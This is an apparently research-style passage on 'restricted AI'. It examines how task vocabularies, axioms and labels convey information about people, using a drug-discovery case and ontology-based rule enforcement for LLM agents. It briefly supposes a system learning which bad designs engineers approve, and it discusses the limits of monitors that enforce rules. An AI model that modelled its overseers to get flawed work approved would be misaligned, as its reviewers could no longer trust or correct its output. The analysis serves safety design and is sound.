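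*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology designed to represent minds. It follows a theory that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s, in which beliefs and desires lead an agent to form intentions, and intentions cause actions. Its 18 competency questions include which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when an agent held a given mental state. The team connected the ontology to large language models and to a platform where a running software agent stores its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

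| Ontology | Purpose | How people can enter |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2015, with SUMO | A common vocabulary for robotics | As humans who know and want things |
| OntoBOT | Matching robots to household tasks | As users whose requests start a task |
| Figat and colleagues' concepts | Specifying robot teams | Not among the core concepts, though a designer sets the objective |
| Belief-desire-intention ontology | Recording what agents think and intend | As agents with mental states |

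An ontology of minds would let a program record that Anna believes the jar is empty and intends to refill it. The ontology alone isn't a human model, because the program would still need some way to find out what Anna believes and to work out what she will do next. Conversely, a robot whose task language has no word for a person could learn to predict its owner from camera footage. The vocabulary affects what a system can easily state, which is different from what it can predict.

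### From useful words to human models

Someone might still argue that restricted AI is impossible in principle, because any useful task language refers to people.

1. People choose the terms of a task language because of what they want done.
2. If they had wanted something else, they would have chosen other terms.
3. So the terms carry information about what people want.
4. A system must receive the terms in order to receive tasks.
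5. So the system receives information about human purposes.
6. A system that receives information about human purposes has a human model.
7. So no system with a useful task language is free of human models.

The first two premises are plainly true of "stained." They are less obviously true of a physics vocabulary. Smith and Ceusters would say that "electron" belongs in it because electrons exist, whatever anyone wants. But realists also have to choose which types to include, so even their task language shows which parts of physics its makers needed. The premises seem true of every task language that people will write, though in some cases the choice of types reveals very little.

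The third premise holds in Kumar and Garrabrant's technical sense of "information," which is mutual information. This measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the choice of terms depends on people's purposes at all, the two have some mutual information, but a given system may not be able to use it. A tablet in an undeciphered script carries information about the person who wrote it, but museum visitors learn almost nothing from it.

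A system can receive information through the selection of terms, through axioms that mention people, and through labels and documentation. How much it receives, and whether it can use that information, depends on the route.

### The selection of terms

For the selection of terms, one can calculate an upper limit. Suppose designers and system start from an agreed pool of 1,000 terms, and the designers choose 20. The number of possible choices is

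C(1000, 20) = 1000! / (20! × 980!) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁴¹

and the base-2 logarithm of this number is about 138. So 138 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any selection, and the selection can convey at most about 138 bits. That is roughly 17 characters of ordinary computer text. If the file lists the 20 terms in an order the designers chose, the order can add up to 61 bits.

This limit is reassuring only if the pool itself carries no information about people, and people made the pool. If someone picked its 1,000 terms from a dictionary of 100,000, that choice could have conveyed up to about 8,000 bits. The tasks carry information too. With 20 two-place predicates and 10 objects, there are 2,000 possible basic statements, and a goal consisting of five of them can convey up to about 48 bits. Three such goals may convey more than the choice of vocabulary did.

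These are upper limits, and most of the bits would concern things like whether the kitchen has a dishwasher. The number of bits is also a poor measure of danger, because a short message can mean a lot to a recipient who already knows the background. If "childproof" is among the 20 terms, a system that has read about families can infer that small children probably live in the home, while a system that has only seen pumps learns just that some predicate is true of some latches.

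### Axioms that mention people

Axioms have no such limit, since a designer can write as many as she likes. An axiom might require that a cabinet containing medicine be locked whenever a child is at home. This puts children into the system's domain and implies that they open cabinets. An imported upper ontology can do the same without the designer noticing, as when SUMO's axioms imply that anything with a purpose has it for some agent.

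A designer can at least search for axioms of this kind, but numbers that depend on facts about people are harder to find. The tower-stacking robots in Figat and colleagues' example have a top speed of one meter per second. That limit might come from their motors, or it might protect people walking among them, and the constraint looks the same either way. A cooking temperature likewise depends on human taste and digestion, but a search program cannot detect this from the number alone.

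### Labels and documentation

Labels and documentation contain the most information about people, at least for a system that can read them. WordNet's entry for the relevant sense of "cabinet" gives its purpose as storage or display, and the entry for "furniture" mentions making a room ready for occupancy. Gruber's and Neuhaus's accounts both depend on such explanations.

A classical planner can't use the meanings of its labels, because it only matches symbols. If an engineer replaces "jar" with "x17" everywhere and gives every other term its own arbitrary name, the planner finds the same plans.

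Many robots now use language models, which do read labels. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language. One system it describes, ViLaIn, takes an instruction and an observed scene and writes the PDDL objects, initial state and goal for a planner. If the translating component was trained on human writing, it contains a great deal of information about people, however plain the PDDL it produces. An engineer who inspected only the planner would therefore wrongly conclude that the robot had no model of people.

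Guo and colleagues also warn that readable wording doesn't prove that a system relies on its content. A robot may describe its task sensibly and then act on something else, so a label like "gift basket" doesn't show that the robot uses what it has learned about gifts. An engineer could test this by changing the label to "basket" and checking whether the robot packs it differently. Researchers ran tests of this general type in 97 of the 105 papers, changing some language-based part of the system and reporting an effect on its behavior.

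### Does information about purposes amount to a human model?

One argument that an AI can model people just by receiving goals from them is that the definition of a human model sets no minimum quality. Suppose a household robot has received a thousand goals, and in nearly all of them the jars end up clean and the cabinets shut. If the robot can extrapolate from these to the next goal, it can predict something its users want, so it has a human model, although a poor one.

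A more capable system could infer a fair amount from the same material about the bodies and habits of whoever uses the kitchen. Jars have mouths wide enough for a hand, shelves stop at a height that an arm can reach, and food is ready at temperatures that kill bacteria. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research by Shah and colleagues on recovering human preferences from the state in which people have left the world. Most of this evidence is in the kitchen rather than the task language, but the task language helps by indicating which facts about the kitchen matter to somebody.

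Many AI systems receive information about human purposes but cannot predict what people will do. *BEHAVIOR-1K* reports tests of three learning methods on three activities, including wiping a dirty table with a wet cloth. The robots learned in simulation by trial and error and received a reward only when they achieved the goal. Those that controlled their motors directly from camera images never succeeded. A version that instead chose among six ready-made actions (pick, place, push, navigate, dip and wipe) wiped the table successfully in 77% of attempts, and a version that also remembered its last few observations did so in 88%.

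The list of actions reflects what chores require of people, and the goal reflects how people like their tables, so both gave these robots information about human purposes. Part of the gain came from the motor skill built into the actions, since the designers had simplified grasping and movement. The robots learned only which action to choose next. They used the designers' choices, but there is no reason to think they could predict anything about the designers.

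A system does not acquire a model of people just by receiving information about human purposes. It also needs enough background knowledge and reasoning ability to connect a stain with someone who dislikes stains, and its training has to reward making the connection. A classical planner lacks both the knowledge and the ability. Rewriting the task language would not remove them from a language model, which got them from its training text.

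The uncertain case between these two is a large learning system, trained only on technical problems, that turns out to be good at finding explanations for whatever it observes. If its tasks come from people, a theory of those people would help it predict what they will ask for, and its designers would have little warning that it had formed one. The small ceiling on the selection of terms is only limited reassurance, because such a system would see many thousands of goals.

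Whether that would be dangerous depends on what the system could predict. In the case of the transit network, Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system might learn which bad designs engineers approve. Knowing that people like clean jars wouldn't help a system learn this, but a record of which designs engineers had accepted and rejected would help a great deal, even in a vocabulary of only tracks, stations and distances.

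## Removing human purposes from a task vocabulary, and what it costs

To make a task language reveal less about people, a designer can rewrite its terms. Drug discovery is a good test case because the work is mostly chemistry but its purpose is human. Suppose a company wants a restricted AI to find a drug for a disease, D. Its engineers try stating the task in ordinary language, then in clinical terms, then in purely chemical terms.

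### One request in three vocabularies

The plain request is SafeDrugFor(x, D), where x is the compound to find and D is the disease. To satisfy it, the system must have some idea of what people regard as safe, which depends on the disease. People with a fatal cancer accept side effects that nobody would accept from a hay fever tablet.

The clinical vocabulary has classes for patients, diseases and adverse effects, so the engineers can spell the request out.

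treats(x, D) ∧ ∀p∀e (Patient(p) ∧ AdverseEffect(e) ∧ causes(x, e, p) → ¬Severe(e))

In words, x treats D and causes no patient a severe adverse effect. The engineers decided how much harm a cure justifies when they defined "severe," so the system no longer has to judge it. But its domain now contains patients, and "adverse" refers to changes in their bodies that they would rather avoid.

The clinical condition is also hard to check. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, describe a medical program that looks up contraindications between two drugs and gets an empty result. Unless the publisher has declared its list complete, the open-world assumption applies and the program can't conclude that there are none. Nobody has recorded anything about a new compound, so a reasoner could never establish that it causes no severe effects.

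The chemical vocabulary replaces the whole request with measurements. The thresholds here are only illustrative.

K(x, T) ≤ 10 nM

K(x, Pᵢ) ≥ 10,000 nM for each i from 1 to 44

0.1 mg/mL ≤ S(x) ≤ 10 mg/mL

T is a protein that the disease depends on, P₁ to P₄₄ are proteins the drug should leave alone, and S is solubility in water. K is the dissociation constant, the concentration (in nanomoles per liter, or nM) at which a compound occupies half the copies of a protein, so a low K means strong binding. The engineers have replaced an open-ended question about harm with a finite list. No term refers to a person or an illness, and a laboratory can measure all 46 quantities without giving the compound to anyone.

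The number 44 comes from a panel that, according to *The Missing Enzymes*, drug companies and contract laboratories have widely adopted. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* lists the panel's contents as 24 receptors from one large family, eight ion channels, seven enzymes, three transporters and two nuclear receptors.

### What the chemistry still reveals

Each protein is on the list because of what happens to people when a drug disturbs it. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure* explains that companies usually choose proteins for their role in the body and their possible clinical consequences. Choosing 44 out of roughly 20,000 human proteins can convey up to about 448 bits, more than three times the limit for choosing 20 terms from 1,000. A system that had studied biology might well recognize the list.

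The thresholds also depend on human bodies. In the simplest model of binding, a compound at concentration c occupies a fraction c/(c + K) of a protein's copies. If K is 10,000 nM, a drug that reaches 10 nM in the blood occupies about 0.1% of the copies, and one that reaches 20,000 nM occupies 67%. So whether binding counts as weak depends on the dose. Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023), in *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, tested 1,958 drugs in 200 assays and used each drug's highest free concentration in blood plasma to judge which of its side activities mattered.

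These clues are about physiology, not what chemists will approve, but a capable system could still infer that whoever wrote the task wants a certain kind of body to keep working.

### What the chemistry leaves out

A compound can satisfy the formula and still harm people. Enzymes other than kinases are the largest class of targets among approved drugs, yet the studies that *The Missing Enzymes* analyzed kept testing the same six, probably because many companies had adopted the 44-protein panel. A compound that blocks some other enzyme would pass. The system's task doesn't refer to that enzyme, so nothing would lead the system to avoid it.

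Harm can also come through T itself. A drug that prevents strokes by blocking a clotting protein can cause bleeding because it does what the formula specifies. *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins* reports that roughly 75% of adverse reactions are associated with a compound's effects on proteins, including the intended one. Even a complete list of proteins would probably miss many of the remaining reactions.

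The list may also exclude good drugs. In Sutherland and colleagues' data, 64% of the links that leading reviews had drawn between particular proteins and harms were not statistically significant, though some may be real but too rare to detect. The data also contained 684 unpublished side activities strong enough to matter at the concentrations patients reach. Still, screening seems to have helped, since *The Missing Enzymes* reports significantly fewer off-target interactions among recent drugs than among those approved over a decade ago.

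The engineers could lengthen the list. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* reports that panels typically hold about 70 to 200 proteins. But a longer list would also reject more harmless compounds. If a harmless compound has an independent 1% chance of failing each test, it passes all 44 about 64% of the time and all 200 only about 13% of the time. Writing a better list also takes more knowledge of people. The Safetyome panel draws on human genetics and pharmacology, so a system given it would get more information about human bodies along with the extra protection.

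### Leaving terms out

Designers have at least four ways to narrow what a vocabulary reveals through its terms, axioms and labels.

| Option | What it narrows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out terms the task doesn't need | The selection of terms, and axioms that mention people | Fewer expressible tasks, and less clarity if definitions go too |
| Restate terms as measurements | Axioms and labels that refer to people | Missed cases that the measurements don't cover |
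| Keep human terms in a separate layer | Whatever the translator holds back | Translation errors that are hard to check |
| Use arbitrary labels | Labels | Readability, and often a language model's performance |

Leaving terms out applies Gruber's principle of minimal commitment to a new purpose. It works well for removing unwanted commitments that come with an imported ontology, such as SUMO's axioms about purposes. But deleting a word doesn't always delete the concept. Suppose the hospital's ontology includes the axiom that makes treatment necessary for being a patient. Patients are then exactly the things that something treats, so a system without the term "Patient" can still describe them using "treats".

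A designer can test whether deleting a word also removes its meaning from the ontology. She makes two copies of the axioms that share the words she intends to keep but have separate versions of the deleted one, Patient and Patient′. Then she uses a reasoner to check whether the two versions must always apply to the same things. If they must, the remaining words already fix the deleted word's meaning. Payne and colleagues describe this kind of check for finding out whether a data source can express a term that a program needs, but it would work equally well here. To remove patients from the hospital's ontology, the designer would have to remove "treats" as well, and then nobody could state a task about treatment.

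Removing axioms while keeping the terms causes a different problem. Payne and colleagues compare two databases that both use the name "Invited_speaker." One has an axiom that defines invited speakers as exactly those who contribute an invited talk. The other only attaches the name to records. Both return results, but the second publisher has not committed to what the name means. Likewise, if the drug company kept the term "binds weakly" and dropped the 10,000 nM threshold, it would reveal a little less about human doses, but its engineers could no longer tell whether a compound had passed.

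### Restating terms as measurements

Measurements make individual conditions easy to check. Two laboratories that disagree about whether a compound is safe may still agree about its solubility. The drawback is incomplete coverage, as with the unlisted enzymes, and it arises in simpler tasks too. An engineer might restate "the jar is stained" as "part of the jar's surface differs in color from the rest." A robot following that description would scrub the printed label. Giving it a picture of the clean jar would solve this, but would reintroduce a human purpose, since the picture shows how somebody wants the jar to look.

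The task also becomes less clear to the people who maintain it. The formula doesn't record why P₁₇ is on the list. Unless that explanation is kept elsewhere, a chemist who learns that P₁₇ is harmless after all can't tell whether anyone had another reason for including it.

### A separate layer for human terms

People or another program can keep the clinical vocabulary and translate each request into chemistry, so that the search system never receives the explanation. No AI system needs the clinical terms if people do the translating, but if a language model does it, as in ViLaIn, the company still has an AI with a lot of knowledge about people.

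WSMO, a framework from two decades ago for describing web services, treated translators between mismatched vocabularies as components in their own right, called mediators. Payne and colleagues want each mediator to declare which terms it accepts and which it produces, so that a program can check before using it whether it can translate between the vocabularies at hand. Such a declaration would show that the drug company's translator turns a disease into a target and a list of proteins to avoid, but not whether those are the right proteins.

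Errors in translation can be hard to see from either side, and even a correct comparison can miss a match if a name was converted wrongly. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, ran a program at a Vietnamese bank that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The program missed two matches because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped the marks on their letters.

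The layer also leaks if information flows back to the system. If the translator adds a protein to the list each time chemists reject a proposed compound, then after a hundred rejections the system has a record of what people object to. The engineers could avoid this by fixing the list in advance, but then the system would go on proposing compounds with a fault they already knew about.

### Arbitrary labels

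Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, measured how arbitrary labels affect language models' planning. They wrote 360 new planning tasks in PDDL, then replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects with random strings.

| System | Tasks solved with meaningful names | Tasks solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
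| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Stronger models lost a smaller share of tasks, so this loss may continue to shrink. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed predicates in a block-stacking domain, leaving every optimal plan unchanged. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. It never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed steps and more steps that the rules didn't allow. But *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that when language models wrote planning programs instead of plans, the programs did better without meaningful names in several settings.

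Replacing names with random strings doesn't always hide what a task is about. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never recognized the other four. One of these was Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. The model still solved 40 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, compared with 44 when the names were in place. This is encouraging for restricted AI, because the model served a human purpose without identifying it, even though its training had surely included plenty about children and sandwiches.

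Arbitrary labels would not help the drug company much, because a system that predicts binding needs each protein's sequence or shape, and a biologist could identify the protein from either. The engineers could instead have a laboratory measure the binding and report only numbers for proteins called P₁ to P₄₄. The system would then have much less information about the body, but it could no longer reason about why a compound binds, and it would probably need many more measurements.

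### What a program can guarantee by enforcing the vocabulary

A program can enforce a vocabulary by refusing any step that breaks a stated rule. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, derives both the rules and the division of labor from an ontology that an expert built on BFO. Sterling divides the labor by starting from the ontology's processes.

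1. List everything each process has to read or change.
2. Group the processes whose lists overlap substantially.
3. Define a role for each group, with access to whatever its processes need.
4. Check that no role can reach anything its processes don't need, and split the role if it can.

At the drug company, measuring binding and measuring solubility both involve compounds, while reviewing a trial involves patients' records. The procedure would probably put the trial review in a separate role, so the program that works with compounds would never receive the records. A designer of restricted AI could use this separation to limit the data a system receives, although Sterling's purpose was to limit the damage a faulty program can do.

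Rules come from the ontology's policy statements and from each process's preconditions. Sterling has found that language models derive both kinds of rule well, and recommends giving them BFO's explanatory document instead of its OWL file, which lacks the wording they need. The program that writes the rules therefore depends on the documentation that a restricted system would do without.

To check the result, a person can follow the main entity, such as a patient, through every stage the ontology allows. If an expert sees a change that should be impossible but that no rule blocks, a rule is missing. Sterling states that a program will enforce a poorly specified rule as reliably as a good one. For example, a program that rejects every compound that binds strongly to a listed protein will still let through a compound that inhibits an unlisted enzyme.

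Rules often concern the order of events, and engineers usually state these in temporal logic. In linear temporal logic, which *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) introduces, formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually." Tuan and Sanyal use it to express a banking rule:

G (amount > 10000 → F file_ctr)

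Whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the program must eventually file a report. They propose extending the logic with a term onto(d, c), which is true at a step if something present at that step is an instance of class c in domain d. The drug company could then write:

G ¬(onto(pharmacology, ListedBinder) ∧ submit)

The program must not submit any compound while it is handling a member of the class ListedBinder. If the ontology defines that class as whatever binds strongly to a listed protein, the engineers can add a forty-fifth protein to the list without changing the rule. Checking class membership takes a manageable amount of time in the restricted versions of OWL, but far more in the full language.

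The guarantee has several limits. A component has to pick out the compounds and proteins from whatever the program is reading, and the logic does not check that component's output. The bank's missed names show how this step can fail. Tuan and Sanyal also warn that a regulation missing from the ontology creates a "systematic blind spot." A monitor watching a live program can never prove that the program broke the $10,000 rule, because the report might still come. For plans that end, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses a version of the logic for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means before the sequence ends.

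Randomness causes a further difficulty. The survey points out that standard temporal logic assumes a system either satisfies a rule or doesn't, but a language model may follow a rule in one run and break it in the next. Tuan and Sanyal propose checking that a rule holds with probability at least 1 − δ over runs of limited length. With δ at 1%, a program that just meets the standard would break the rule about ten times in a thousand runs.

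They haven't tested this formal part. Their experiments instead used ontologies to write test cases for AI agents. Test suites written from a structured ontology covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, not significantly more than suites written from the same content as plain text. Tuan founded the company whose platform they evaluated.

### One task vocabulary or many

Payne and colleagues argue that a universal task ontology, which would spare designers from repeating this work for each application, would be "neither realistic nor necessary." They propose that each application list the terms its tasks need and take them from existing domain ontologies. In their example, a conference chair wants researchers who have published recently on knowledge engineering but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. The task needs six terms, including Researcher, Paper and Invited_speaker.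 A database whose schema defines only three of them covers half the task, and a program can check this before sending a query. A medical program would take its terms from SNOMED CT instead.

There is a good case for sharing more than that. A program can judge in advance whether a data source suits its task only if the program and the publisher describe tasks in the same terms, and Payne and colleagues concede that their scheme needs a shared ontology of task types. They also warn that databases may attach conflicting axioms to the same name, the false agreement that led Guarino to favor a single top level. Inspectors of restricted AI could search one shared vocabulary for terms about people instead of searching each company's.

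Payne and colleagues are probably right about scope. A vocabulary that could express every task would need words for every human purpose, and a restricted system is supposed to do without those words. A shared vocabulary for one science is more promising. If every drug company gave its system the same catalogue of all human proteins, the catalogue wouldn't show which proteins a particular company cared about. But the company would still have to state its task, which would identify the same 44 proteins.
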